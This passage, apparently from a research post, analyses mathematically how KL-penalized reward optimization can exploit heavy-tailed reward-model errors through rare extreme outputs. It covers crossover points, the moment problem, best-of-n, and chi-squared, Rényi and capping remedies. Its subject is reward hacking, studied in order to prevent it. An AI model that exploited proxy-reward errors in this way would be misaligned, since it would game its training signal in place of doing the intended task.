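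Layer normalization in its usual form, by contrast, bounds a layer's H values. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so no normalized value can exceed √H in size. The 2018 paper's remark that normalization methods leave the tails unchanged therefore seems wrong for layer normalization. A transformer reward model that normalizes its last layer and then takes a weighted sum has a bounded score for the same reason.

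### The KL cost of raising the mean by about 10

With c = 10, the construction of Kwa and colleagues raises the mean error by about 10. It raises the probability of errors above a threshold t from the base value q = F̄(t) to p = 10/t. For the Weibull error with k = ½ and λ = 1, setting t = 1,000 gives log(1/q) = √1,000 ≈ 31.6 and log p ≈ −4.6. Outputs with errors above t then contribute p·log(p/q) = 0.01·(31.6 − 4.6) = 0.27 nats to the KL divergence and the other outputs contribute −0.01, for a total of 0.26 nats. The table gives the KL divergence for four distributions at three thresholds. The lognormal has μ = 0 and σ = 1.

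| Error distribution | KL at t = 100 | KL at t = 1,000 | KL at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.0009 |
| Weibull, k = ½ | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.0099 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Standard normal | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

The true rise in the mean is slightly more than 10 when errors above t tend to exceed t by a wide margin. At t = 1,000, the rise is 11.6 for the lognormal, 10.6 for the Weibull and 10.0 for the other two.

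The KL divergence required follows the pattern derived in the previous section, falling toward zero only for the lognormal and Weibull errors. The Weibull error takes less KL divergence to exploit than the lognormal at t = 100 but more at t = 1,000, because the lognormal's tail becomes the thicker of the two near x = 470.

The figures for the two light-tailed errors overstate the KL divergence an optimizer would need, because concentrating on rare, extreme outputs is an inefficient way to raise their means. Exponential tilting raises the mean with the least KL divergence. Raising it by 10 this way takes 7.6 nats for the exponential error and 50 for the normal one.

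Suppose that β = 10 and that the true value is the same for every output, so that only the error matters. At t = 1,000 the construction improves the penalized objective by 11.6 − 2.1 = 9.5 for the lognormal error and by 10.6 − 2.6 = 8.0 for the Weibull. The same penalty almost completely suppresses the exploitation of light-tailed errors, since even the best possible policy improves the objective by only about 0.05 for either the exponential or the normal error.

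These high rewards at low KL divergence rely on very rare outputs. At t = 1,000,000, the new policy produces an output above the threshold once in 100,000 attempts. The base policy does so with probability about 10⁻⁴³ for the lognormal error and 10⁻⁴³⁴ for the Weibull. Probabilities this small are not unusual for language models, because almost any particular long text is that improbable. A 500-token text with an average surprisal of 2 nats per token has probability exp(−1,000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. A model can easily produce such a text if training singles it out, but it is hard to discover which of the countless improbable texts has the enormous score.

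### Crossover points

By the earlier argument, a policy that always produces errors above x has a penalized objective of more than

x − β·log(1/F̄(x))

if the error is all that varies. The crossover point is the x at which this expression climbs back to zero and turns positive for good. At that point exp(x/β)·F̄(x) equals 1, and from there on the exponential factor has more than made up for the rarity of the errors.

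For a Weibull error with shape k below 1 and β above λ, the crossover is at

x = λ·(β/λ)^(1/(1−k))

and the chance of exceeding it in one draw is exp(−(β/λ)^(k/(1−k))). With λ = 1, β = 10 and k = ½, the crossover is at 10² = 100. The chance of exceeding it is exp(−10), or about one in 22,000. With k = 0.9 the exponent 1/(1 − k) is 10, which puts the crossover at 10¹⁰ and the chance of exceeding it at exp(−10⁹).

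The lognormal has no equally simple formula, so the values below come from solving the equation numerically with the exact tail. All four rows use β = 10, with λ = 1 for the Weibull and μ = 0 for the lognormal.

| Error distribution | Crossover point | Chance of exceeding it | Level exceeded once in a million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = ½ | 100 | 1 in 22,000 | 191 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 152 | 1 in 3.9 million | 116 |
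| Lognormal, σ = 0.1 | about 60,700 | about exp(−6,070) | 1.6 |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 10¹⁰ | exp(−10⁹) | 18.5 |

Scale explains some of the contrast between the two lognormals. With σ = 0.1 the standard deviation is only 0.10, so β = 10 is a far stronger penalty relative to the error than when σ = 1. Reducing β to 0.47 for σ = 0.1 makes the two cases comparable in units of standard deviation. This lowers the crossover to about 1,160, but the chance of exceeding it is still only about exp(−2,500). A lognormal with such a small σ is nearly normal over any range that sampling could reach.

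The hazard rate explains these crossovers. It is the slope of log(1/F̄(x)), or the number of extra nats of KL divergence needed to raise the error by one point. One more point of error offsets the penalty on 1/β nats, so moving further into the tail improves the regularized objective once the hazard rate drops below 1/β. The hazard rate is constant for an exponential error and rises for a normal one. For the Weibull error with k = ½ and λ = 1, it is 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.1 at x = 25.

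There is therefore a valley between ordinary errors and the crossover. In the Weibull example with k = ½, x − 10√x falls to −25 at x = 25 before returning to zero at x = 100. With k = 0.9, the minimum is about −390 million, at x ≈ 3.5 billion. An optimizer that moved outward through this family of policies in small steps, keeping only improvements, would stop long before reaching the crossover. Other routes exist, including the construction with probability c/t, but they also need outputs from far out in the tail.

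The penalty coefficient β strongly affects all these numbers, though no value of it restores a finite optimum. Doubling β to 20 moves the crossover for k = ½ from 100 to 400, and the chance of exceeding it drops from one in 22,000 to one in 485 million. When the penalty is weak, draws can exceed the crossover fairly often even if the tail is nearly exponential. For k = 0.9 and β = 1.2, the crossover is at 6.2, and about one draw in 170 exceeds it.

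Powers of a normal variable cover the same range. With β = 10, the crossover for |Z|³ is at 178, and one draw in 54 million exceeds it. For |Z|⁸ the crossover is at 19, and one draw in seven exceeds it. Neither has an MGF, but only the eighth power would cause trouble within a few samples.

### Whether such errors exist and can be found

For all these heavy-tailed errors, the divergence is mathematically certain at every β. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the reward model makes errors beyond the crossover point and whether training can find the outputs that have them.

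A reward model's scores may be bounded, even though a Weibull variable can be arbitrarily large. Consider a model whose last layer has 4,096 normalized values. If the squares of the weights that combine them into a score sum to 1, the score cannot exceed √4,096 = 64. A Weibull curve with k = ½ and λ = 1 might fit the observed errors very well, yet with β = 10 the model could not produce errors past the crossover at 100 unless the true value were below −36. Halving β to 5 would move the crossover to 25, well within the model's range.

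A million samples from the base policy would contain about 45 Weibull errors above 100 when k = ½, but would have only about a 23% chance of containing a lognormal error above 152 when σ = 1. Training could find such errors more often because it changes the policy as it goes, and so could a direct search for high-scoring text, which need not sample from the base policy.

With k = 0.9 and β = 10, deleting every output with an error above 10¹⁰ would give the penalized problem a finite optimum. The deletion would change the base policy's probabilities by only about exp(−10⁹), which is too small for any experiment that samples from the base policy to detect.

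## Why finite moments do not settle whether exponential reweighting converges

An error whose moments are all finite might seem certain to have a finite exponential average as well. After all, the exponential function is a sum of powers:

exp(tX) = 1 + tX + t²X²/2! + t³X³/3! + ⋯

When X is nonnegative and t is positive, no term is negative, so one may average the sum term by term:

E[exp(tX)] = 1 + t·E[X] + t²·E[X²]/2! + t³·E[X³]/3! + ⋯

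If every moment is finite, every term in the series is finite, but infinitely many finite terms can still have an infinite sum. The sum is finite only if the moments grow slowly enough relative to the factorials that divide them.

### How fast the moments can grow

The root test, a standard test for power series, gives an exact criterion. A nonnegative X has an MGF exactly when

( E[X^n]/n! )^(1/n)

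stays bounded as n grows. If these roots are bounded, the series converges for small positive t. If they are unbounded, it diverges for every positive t. Lin (2017), in *Recent Developments on the Moment Problem*, gives an equivalent version that divides the n-th root of E[X^n] by n, which works because the n-th root of n! is close to n/e for large n.

The criterion also shows how large β must be. If the roots approach a limit L, the MGF is finite for t below 1/L, so the penalized problem has an optimum for every β above L. An exponential error with mean 1 has E[X^n] = n!, so every root is 1 and any β above 1 is enough.

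For a Weibull error the roots grow like n^(1/k − 1), so they are bounded only when k is at least 1. With k = ½, λ = 1 and β = 10, the terms of the series begin 1, 0.2, 0.12, 0.12, 0.17, 0.30 and keep rising without limit. With k = 0.9 and the same β, the terms shrink until n is about 350 million and then start to grow.

For a lognormal error, the n-th root of E[X^n] is exp(μ + nσ²/2), which grows exponentially with n. The n-th root of n! grows only in proportion to n, so the n-th root of E[X^n]/n! is unbounded for every σ above 0.

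Reward errors can also be negative, but replacing every negative error with zero changes exp(tX) by at most 1, so one can apply the criterion to the positive part of the error alone. Lin's version for signed variables uses the moments of |X| and so tests both tails, which is stricter than the penalized problem requires. An error equal to minus a lognormal variable fails that test, yet its MGF is finite at every positive t. A reward model with such errors sometimes scores answers far too low, but maximizing its scores does not favor those answers.

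The series is a reliable test only for positive t. For the lognormal it diverges at every t except zero, as *The Laplace transform of the lognormal distribution* points out, even though the average of exp(tX) is finite when t is negative. At negative t the terms alternate in sign, and averaging them one by one is no longer valid.

### A lognormal that looks almost normal

This example uses a lognormal error with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, and t = 1, which corresponds to β = 1. The error has mean 1.005 and standard deviation 0.10. Its skewness, a measure of asymmetry, is 0.30, and its excess kurtosis, which compares the weight of its tails with a normal distribution's, is 0.16. Both are 0 for a normal variable, while for an exponential variable they are 2 and 6. By these measures the lognormal looks far safer than the exponential, which does have an MGF.

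The n-th term of the series is exp(0.005n²)/n!.

| n | Size of the n-th term |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻¹³⁷ |
| 647 | 3 × 10⁻⁶³¹ |
| 1,223 | 16 |
| 2,000 | about 10²⁹⁵⁰ |

The terms shrink from n = 1 until n = 647, then grow, and from n = 1,223 on they all exceed 1. The first dozen terms sum to 2.746, and the next several hundred do not change any digit that a computer would normally print. A program that stopped once the terms fell below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would return 2.746, even though the average is infinite.

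The low moments do not reveal that exponential reweighting diverges, because they depend very little on the far tail that causes the divergence. Multiplying a lognormal density by x^n and rescaling gives another lognormal density with μ replaced by μ + nσ², so the n-th moment depends mostly on errors near exp(μ + nσ²). For μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, the first four moments depend mostly on errors close to 1, while the 647th depends mostly on errors near 650, which the base policy produces with probability below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰.

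### Any finite list of moments leaves the question open

No finite number of moments can settle whether exponential reweighting converges. For any finite list of lognormal moments, some bounded distribution has exactly the same moments, and a bounded distribution has a finite MGF at every t.

Gaussian quadrature produces such a distribution. This numerical method replaces an integral with a weighted sum over N points and reproduces the first 2N − 1 moments. *Data-based Automatic Discretization of Nonparametric Distributions* (2018) gives a short proof. It uses a polynomial p of degree N whose product with any polynomial of lower degree averages to zero under the original distribution. The N points are the roots of p, which are all real and lie within the distribution's range.

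Any polynomial of degree at most 2N − 1 can be divided by p and written as p·q + r, where q and r have degree below N. The product p·q averages to zero under the original distribution, by the choice of p, and it is zero at the N points because p is zero there. So only r contributes to either average, and N suitably chosen weights on the points reproduce the original average of every polynomial of degree below N. These weights are positive and sum to 1, so they are probabilities.

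An error that equals 1.31 with probability 97.6% and 15.36 with probability 2.4% has the same mean, variance and skewness as the lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1. With β = 10, the best value of the penalized objective is 2.03 for the two-point error, not far above the base policy's mean of 1.65, but it is infinite for the lognormal.

A distribution that closely resembles the lognormal can replace the two-point distribution in this argument. Cutting off the lognormal density at a very large value T changes the chosen moments very slightly, and multiplying the remaining density by 1 plus a small polynomial restores them exactly. If T is large enough, the correction is tiny everywhere below T, because the part of each moment that the cut removes shrinks faster than any power of T grows. The resulting density is almost indistinguishable from the lognormal up to T, has the same chosen moments, and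 has an MGF.

Matching a long list of moments can require very large errors. If no error exceeds B, then E[X^n] is at most B times E[X^(n−1)], so B must be at least E[X^n]/E[X^(n−1)]. To match the first 99 moments of the lognormal with σ = 1, a distribution must include errors of at least exp(98.5), or about 6 × 10⁴². With σ = 0.1, the errors need to reach only about 2.7.

Changing a light tail to a heavy one is just as easy. Suppose the error is exponential with mean 1, except that with probability 10⁻³⁰ it comes from the lognormal with σ = 1. The tenth moment of the exponential is 3,628,800 and that of the lognormal is about 5 × 10²¹, so the mixture's tenth moment is higher by only about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The first nine change even less. But the mixture's MGF is at least 10⁻³⁰ times the lognormal's, so it is infinite at every positive t. With a smaller lognormal share, the same holds for a longer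 list of moments. A tiny adjustment to the exponential density over a bounded range will make the listed moments match exactly.

The lognormal's small share does move the crossover point farther out. A probability of 10⁻³⁰ adds 69 nats to the KL divergence of a policy that always produces a lognormal error. With β = 10, the crossover point goes from 152 for the pure lognormal to about 955 for the mixture. The mixture exceeds 955 about three times in 10⁴² draws. No realistic sample from the base policy would reveal the lognormal component, and neither would the first ten moments, even if they were known to eight significant figures.

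A finite list of moments constrains the tail of a distribution, but only polynomially. Lindsay and Basak (2000) show in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)* that the constraint is much tighter in the tail than in the center. The note *If two random variables X and Y have the same first few moments* gives their bound: if two distributions share their first 2p moments, the probabilities they give to values up to x differ by at most 1/P(x), where P is a polynomial of degree 2p.

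If two distributions have the same mean and variance, their cumulative probabilities at x differ by at most 1/(1 + z²), where z is the distance of x from the mean in standard deviations. At ten standard deviations, this bound is about 1%. Matching more moments replaces 1 + z² with a polynomial of higher degree and tightens the bound, but exponential tilting multiplies the tail by exp(x/β), which outgrows every polynomial. A difference in the tail that leaves every matched moment unchanged can therefore still make the normalizer infinite.

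### The moment problem

The infinite sequence of moments determines whether a nonnegative error has an MGF, since the growth criterion uses only the moments. However, the sequence does not always determine the distribution itself. The lognormal is the best-known example of a distribution that shares all its moments with others. The question of when moments determine a distribution is called the moment problem, which Thomas Stieltjes studied in the 1890s.

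Let f be the lognormal density with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and define

f_r(x) = f(x)·[ 1 + r·sin(2π log x) ]

for some r between −1 and 1. Since the sine is never below −1, f_r is never negative. The extra term contributes the following to the n-th moment, after the substitution s = log x:

r/√(2π) · ∫ exp(ns − s²/2)·sin(2πs) ds

Completing the square turns exp(ns − s²/2) into exp(n²/2)·exp(−(s − n)²/2). Replacing s with s + n centers the bell curve at zero and turns the sine into sin(2π(s + n)), which equals sin(2πs) because n is a whole number. The integrand is now an even function times an odd one, so its integral is zero. Taking n = 0 confirms that f_r is a probability density, and taking the other values of n shows that its moments equal those of f.

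Berg and Pedersen (2026), in *On the entropy of the log-normal distribution*, trace this example to an 1894 paper by Stieltjes. Lin credits Chris Heyde with first presenting it in probabilistic terms, in 1963, and many statisticians know it as Heyde's example.

With r = 1, the density in this family is twice the lognormal density at x = 1.28 and zero at x = 2.12, and the pattern repeats each time x grows by a factor of e. The entropies that Berg and Pedersen calculate imply that its KL divergence from the lognormal is about 0.31 nats. A new policy could therefore move that far from π0 without changing any moment of the error.

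Some discrete distributions also have the same moments. Lecture slides by Stoyanov include one that takes only the values …, 1/e, 1, e, e², …, with the probability of e^m proportional to exp(−m²/2). The proof uses the same shift by a whole number, applied to a sum instead of an integral. According to Lin, whenever the moments do not determine a distribution, infinitely many continuous and infinitely many discrete distributions share them.

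Maximum entropy, the rule that selects the most spread-out density consistent with the known moments, does not single out the lognormal from the other densities with the same moments. Berg and Pedersen showed that the density f_r with r ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ has a higher entropy, though only by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. This disproved the claim in a 2024 paper by Novi Inverardi and Tagliani that the lognormal has the highest entropy of them all.

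None of these alternatives has an MGF. For nonnegative variables, this follows directly from the growth criterion. It also holds for variables that take negative values. If the upper tail of such a variable had an MGF, the moments of its positive part would grow no faster than C^n·n! for some constant C. Its odd moments can't be larger than those of its positive part, so they could not grow as fast as exp(n²/2).

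### Determined by its moments, but without an MGF

The moments of a Weibull error determine its distribution exactly when k ≥ ½, but the error has an MGF only when k ≥ 1. For ½ ≤ k < 1, the penalized problem therefore diverges at every β even though the moments determine the distribution.

The threshold of ½ comes from a condition that G. H. Hardy published in 1917 and 1918, which Stoyanov and Lin (2012) discuss in *Hardy's condition in the moment problem for probability distributions*. Under this condition, the moments of a nonnegative X determine its distribution if √X has an MGF. The square root of a Weibull variable with shape k is Weibull with shape 2k, so it has an MGF when k is at least ½. Hardy's condition allows moments to grow like C^n·(2n)!, whereas an MGF for X itself allows only C^n·n!. The moments of the Weibull with k = ½ and λ = 1 are exactly (2n)!, which is just slow enough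 to determine the distribution but much too fast for an MGF.

Below ½, a different condition shows that the moments leave the distribution open. M. G. Krein proposed it in 1944, and Stoyanov (2000), in *Krein condition in probabilistic moment problems*, studies its versions for the whole line and for the positive half-line. On the half-line, other distributions share the moments of a positive density f if

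∫ −log f(x²)/(1 + x²) dx

is finite over positive x. For a Weibull density, −log f(x²) grows like x^(2k), so the integral converges at large x when 2k is below 1. Stieltjes also gave an explicit example for the density exp(−x^¼)/24, whose tail has shape ¼ apart from slower factors. Multiplying it by 1 + r·sin(x^¼) leaves every moment unchanged.

The thresholds change when errors are two-sided. For densities proportional to exp(−|x|^α) on the whole line, *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* (2020) shows that the moments determine the distribution when α is at least 1 and not when it is smaller. In this symmetric family, the moments therefore determine the distribution exactly when it has an MGF. Uniqueness can also depend on the lower tail. According to Lin, if Z is a standard normal variable, the moments of |Z|³ determine its distribution but the moments of Z³ do not, even though both have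 upper tails of shape ⅔ and neither has an MGF.

Uniqueness and an MGF can therefore occur in any combination:

| Error | MGF at small positive t | Do the moments determine the distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | finite | yes |
| Weibull, k from ½ up to 1 | infinite | yes |
| Weibull, k below ½ | infinite | no |
| Lognormal | infinite | no |
| Minus a lognormal | finite | no |

An MGF that is finite on both sides of zero guarantees that the moments determine the distribution, but the penalized problem needs the MGF to be finite only on the positive side. Researchers are still studying conditions for uniqueness, and Wei and Zhang (2025), in *A new moment determinacy condition for probability distributions*, add one that is easy to check. *The impact of Stieltjes' work on continued fractions and orthogonal polynomials* recounts that moments always determine a distribution on a bounded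 interval. But a bounded error always has an MGF, so there is no need to compute its moments to show that one exists.

Even when the moments determine the distribution, matching more and more of them does not show whether exponential reweighting diverges. Gaussian quadrature approximates the Weibull error with k = ½ by distributions on two points, then three, then four, and so on. Any given moment of these distributions equals the Weibull's once there are enough points. No other distribution has the Weibull's moments, so the quadrature distributions converge to the Weibull, by a theorem of Fréchet and Shohat that Lin quotes. Each quadrature distribution is bounded, so the penalized problem has a finite optimum at every β, but with the Weibull error it has no finite optimum at any β.

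## What finite moments do control, and what capping the reward changes

Finite moments do limit how far an optimizer can raise the mean error, provided that something other than KL divergence measures its distance from the base policy. The simplest such limit needs only a finite variance. Write w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) for the density ratio. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared distance of w from 1 under the base policy:

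χ²(π‖π0) = E0[(w − 1)²]

### The variance bound

Multiplying by w turns base probabilities into new ones, so the mean error under the new policy is E0[wX]. Let m be the base policy's mean error. Since w averages 1 under the base policy,

E_π[X] − m = E0[(w − 1)(X − m)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Therefore

E_π[X] − m ≤ √( Var(X) · χ²(π‖π0) )

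The bound requires only that the error have finite variance, and it is exact for some policies. For example, if the error is lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a policy weights each output in proportion to its error, the reweighted error is lognormal with μ = 1 and the same σ. Its mean rises from 1.65 to 4.48, an increase of 2.83. The chi-squared divergence is 1.72 and the original standard deviation is 2.16, so the bound is also 2.16·√1.72 = 2.83.

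Replacing β·KL with β·χ² in the training objective would therefore make its optimum value finite again. The gain is at most √(Var(X)·χ²), so the gain minus the penalty β·χ² is at most Var(X)/(4β). For this lognormal and β = 10, that bound is 0.12 points, whereas the KL-penalized objective has no upper limit. The same inequality holds for any quantity with a finite variance and, when applied to −V, it limits how far the true value can fall.

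Higher moments allow weaker measures of divergence. For any p above 1, let q = p/(p − 1). Hölder's inequality gives

E_π[X] − m ≤ ( E0|X − m|^p )^(1/p) · ( E0|w − 1|^q )^(1/q)

With p = 2, this is the variance bound. With p = 10, q is 10/9, so large density ratios contribute much less to the bound, but the error must have a finite tenth moment.

The Rényi divergence puts all these measures on one scale. For an order q above 1 it is

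D_q(π‖π0) = log E0[w^q] / (q − 1)

It never decreases as q rises, it equals log(1 + χ²) at q = 2, and it approaches the KL divergence as q falls to 1. For a nonnegative error, Hölder's inequality applied to E0[wX] becomes

E_π[X] ≤ exp(D_q/p) · ( E0[X^p] )^(1/p)

If every moment is finite, a bound on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 therefore bounds the mean error. This argument fails for KL, which is the divergence of order 1, because the matching p would be infinite and the p-th root of the p-th moment grows without limit as p increases for any unbounded error. A bound based on KL needs a finite MGF instead.

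### Why the same argument fails for KL

Both divergences are averages under the new policy:

KL = E_π[log w] and χ² = E_π[w] − 1

An output that the new policy produces a fraction p of the time, with density ratio w, adds p·log w to the KL divergence and p·w to the chi-squared divergence. Suppose the base policy produces some output once in a trillion draws. The new policy can produce that output about 4.3% of the time under a KL limit of 1 nat, but only about once in a million draws under a chi-squared limit of 1.

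The construction with probability c/t depends on this gap. It raises the probability of exceeding t from F̄(t) to c/t, so its chi-squared divergence is roughly c²/(t²·F̄(t)). If the variance is finite, t²·F̄(t) tends to zero as t grows, so the chi-squared divergence increases without limit while the KL divergence tends to zero. The table continues the earlier example with c = 10.

| Threshold t | Lognormal, σ = 1: KL | Lognormal: χ² | Weibull, k = ½: KL | Weibull: χ² |
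|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 4,900 | 0.67 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 4 × 10⁷ | 0.26 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 10³³ | 0.0099 | 10⁴²⁴ |

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling keeps every density ratio low without any penalty. If scores have a continuous distribution, let u be the fraction of base-policy outputs that score below a given output. All n − 1 other draws must score lower for this one to win, so its density ratio is n·u^(n−1), which never exceeds n. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio under the best-of-n policy gives

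KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives both by writing the score as an increasing function of an exponential variable, which reduces every case to the largest of n exponentials.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL formula is in general only an upper bound, though many papers used it as if it were always exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is. The gap between the formula and the true divergence is small when repeated draws are unlikely. If scores are all distinct and no output has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about two millionths of a nat for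 n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻¹².

Since the density ratio is at most n, the expected error is finite for every n whenever the base mean is finite. Its growth depends on the tail. Suppose that the true value is constant, so that the highest score has the largest error. The p-th moment of the largest of n nonnegative errors is at most n times that of a single one. For a lognormal error this gives

E[largest of n] ≤ n^(1/p) · exp(μ + pσ²/2)

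The right-hand side is smallest at p = √(2 log n)/σ, where it equals exp(μ + σ√(2 log n)). This is also the true growth rate, although convergence is slow. The largest of n Weibull errors grows like λ·(log n)^(1/k). Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound of that order for all sub-Weibull variables of shape k below 1, even dependent ones, and show that independent Weibull draws attain it.

| n | KL | χ² | Expected largest error, lognormal (σ = 1) | Expected largest error, Weibull (k = ½) |
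|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.62 | 49 | 13.6 | 28.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5,000 | 49.5 | 97.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 500,000 | 134 | 209 |

The variance bound is fairly tight at n = 100, where it limits the rise in the lognormal mean to 15.2 and the actual rise is 11.9. At n = 1,000,000, it limits the rise to about 1,500, and the actual rise is 132. Higher moments give a tighter bound there, exp(σ√(2 log n)), which limits the mean itself to 192.

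Best-of-n has close to the highest mean error possible for a policy whose density ratios are at most n. The policy that reaches the maximum draws only from the 1/n of base outputs with the largest errors. For the Weibull and n = 1,000,000, its mean error is about 220, against 209 for best-of-n.

### Using the maximum only occasionally

Best-of-n has a modest KL divergence, and its errors grow slowly with n, but other policies with the same KL divergence can have larger errors. For a Weibull error with k = ½, the gain from best-of-n grows like the square of log n, while the divergence grows only like log n. A policy can exploit this difference by using best-of-n with a very large n a small share of the time.

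The randomized selector of Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does this with n Weibull draws. If it deliberately picks the largest with probability ε, it selects the largest with total probability ε + (1 − ε)/n instead of 1/n, and the information that its choice carries about the draws is

I = (1 − 1/n)(1 − ε)·log(1 − ε) + (ε + (1 − ε)/n)·log(1 + (n − 1)ε)

The second term dominates, and for large n it is about ε·log n. Setting ε = c/log n keeps I below c nats, but the expected selected value is still at least c/log n times the expected maximum. This lower bound grows like (log n)^(1/k − 1).

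With k = ½, λ = 1 and c = 1, the expected error is 7.8 at n = 100, 17 at n = 10⁶ and 233 at n = 10¹⁰⁰. The information at these values of n is 0.51, 0.74 and 0.97 nats. For a lognormal error, the expected value also grows without limit, like exp(σ√(2 log n))/log n. For an exponential error, the expected value stays bounded because the maximum grows only in proportion to log n.

The chi-squared version of the information grows with n in a way that KL misses. It equals (n − 1)ε², which is about 5 at n = 100 and 5,200 at n = 1,000,000. Because the maximum is chosen only rarely, the information is smaller by a factor of ε², but this reduction is far too small to offset the growth in n.

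### A penalty between KL and chi-squared

KL balls are too permissive for worst-case risk analysis around a reference model in the middle grade. Kruse and colleagues found that the usual alternative is too restrictive.

Polynomial divergences, which are increasing functions of the Rényi divergences, are too restrictive for worst-case analysis. Around a lognormal with parameter σ, the ball of order a contains other lognormals only if their σ² is below a/(a − 1) times the original. At order 2, where the measure is half the chi-squared divergence, their σ² must be less than twice the original. The ball contains no power law at any radius, so an analyst who suspects that losses follow a power law would get a worst case that ignores that possibility.

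Shrinking the ball does not help in either case. Kruse and colleagues prove that if some heavier-tailed distribution has finite divergence from the reference, then every ball of positive radius around the reference contains a distribution with essentially the same heavier tail. They construct it by keeping the reference density up to a high cutoff and attaching a scaled copy of the heavier tail beyond it.

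Excluding heavy-tailed alternatives is an advantage for reward optimization, but a chi-squared penalty on whole texts would forbid many small, harmless changes along with the dangerous ones, because density ratios multiply along a text. If a policy changes each of 500 independent tokens so that the average of w² is 1.1, the average for the whole text is 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. The KL divergence of the same change is at most 47.7 nats.

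The penalty that Kruse and colleagues built in between has the general form E0[F(w)]. KL corresponds to F(w) = w·log w and chi-squared to F(w) = w² − 1. For a lognormal reference with σ² = ½, their choice for large w is, up to constants,

F(w) = w · exp( θ·√(log w) )

and for general σ the exponent is θσ·√(2 log w). Below a cutoff they keep w·log w. The parameter θ, which must exceed 1, sets which moment an alternative distribution needs to have: the ball admits power laws with a finite moment of order θ and excludes those with heavier tails.

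The formula follows from the size that a lognormal error exceeds with probability 1/w, which is roughly exp(σ√(2 log w)) when μ = 0. The penalty per use of an output is approximately that size raised to the power θ. For w = 10¹² and σ = 1, the penalty per use is 27.6 with KL, about 3,600 with this formula at θ = 1.1, and 10¹² with chi-squared.

Kruse and colleagues prove that the worst-case mean is then finite for lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull references. The worst-case distribution is not a power law, although the ball contains power laws. For a lognormal reference, its tail is roughly lognormal, with σ² multiplied by θ²/(θ² − 1), which is 4/3 at θ = 2.

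The penalty has to match the tail of the reward error, so for a Weibull reference the factor exp(θσ√(2 log w)) becomes (log w)^(θ/k). Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2019), in *The joint impact of F-divergences and reference models*, prove that no single divergence of this form suits every reference model. Their later paper, *A toolkit for robust risk assessment using F-divergences* (2021), gives further examples for lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull models, with open-source software. Someone training a language model would first need to know how the reward error behaves far beyond the sampled range, because underestimating the tail could leave the penalty too weak.

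### Rényi divergence and sub-Weibull rewards

A Rényi penalty does not need to match the tail so closely. Zhang and colleagues assume that the proxy reward is sub-Weibull with shape k, meaning that for some scale C the average of exp((|U − E0[U]|/C)^k) is at most 2. Their Theorem 5.2 then states that for any order α above 1,

E_π[U] − E0[U] ≤ C·( 2^(1/k)·[D_α(π‖π0) + c]^(1/k) + 2 )

where c depends only on α and k. For a fixed budget the right-hand side is finite, so the reward cannot diverge. It grows like the budget to the power 1/k, which matches best-of-n, whose Rényi divergence is close to log n. As α falls toward 1, c goes to infinity and the guarantee disappears, as it must for KL.

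The theorem is uninformative for small divergence budgets, because it allows a gain of more than 2C even at zero divergence, when the two policies are identical. The variance bound is informative in that range because it limits the gain to √(Var(U)·(exp(D_2) − 1)), which goes to zero as the divergence does.

Lognormal errors fall outside the theorem because they are not sub-Weibull, but Hölder's inequality covers them. A budget of d on the divergence of order α also limits every lower order, so any p from α/(α − 1) upward is available. Choosing p = √(2d)/σ, when that is large enough, gives

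E_π[X] ≤ exp( μ + σ√(2d) )

For σ = 1 and α = 2, this bound applies once d reaches 2 nats. At d = 2 and μ = 0, it limits the mean error to e² ≈ 7.4. A KL limit of 2 nats would put no upper bound on the mean error.

Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy under a Rényi budget. Unless the budget is large enough to put all probability on the highest-scoring outputs, the density ratio is proportional to

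(U − s)^(1/(α − 1)) for U above a threshold s, and zero below it

The protection against extreme rewards, which they attribute to this truncation, comes from the weights growing like a power of U instead of like exp(U/β), as in exponential tilting. The truncation removes low-scoring outputs, and the weights still increase without limit as U grows. Power-law weights require only a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), which is the second moment for α = 2 and the eleventh for α = 1.1. Lognormal and Weibull errors have finite moments of every order.

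### Capping the reward

One can also keep the KL penalty and cap the reward. Replacing U with min(U, B) makes the average of exp(min(U, B)/β) finite at every β, and the penalized objective cannot exceed B. All outputs above the cap also receive the same weight, so the optimizer gains nothing by choosing an enormous error over one just above B.

The effect of capping depends strongly on the level of the cap. For a Weibull error with k = ½ and λ = 1, a constant true value of zero, and β = 10, the crossover point is 100 and the base policy's mean reward is 2. The best value of the penalized objective is 4.7 with a cap of 50, 12.7 with a cap of 100, 63 with a cap of 200, and 685 with a cap of 1,000. A cap far above the crossover point guarantees that an optimum exists, but the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on outputs whose reward equals the cap.

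The cap must also apply to each score, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the mean reward E[U]. Once the mean is high, raising it further brings almost no benefit, so the optimizer does best by reducing the KL divergence toward zero. This selects policies of the c/t kind, which produce extreme scores very rarely.

### Transforming the reward

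A transformation compresses large scores without making them equal. The logarithm of a lognormal variable is normal, so a KL-penalized problem with log X as its reward has an optimum at every β. The normalizer is

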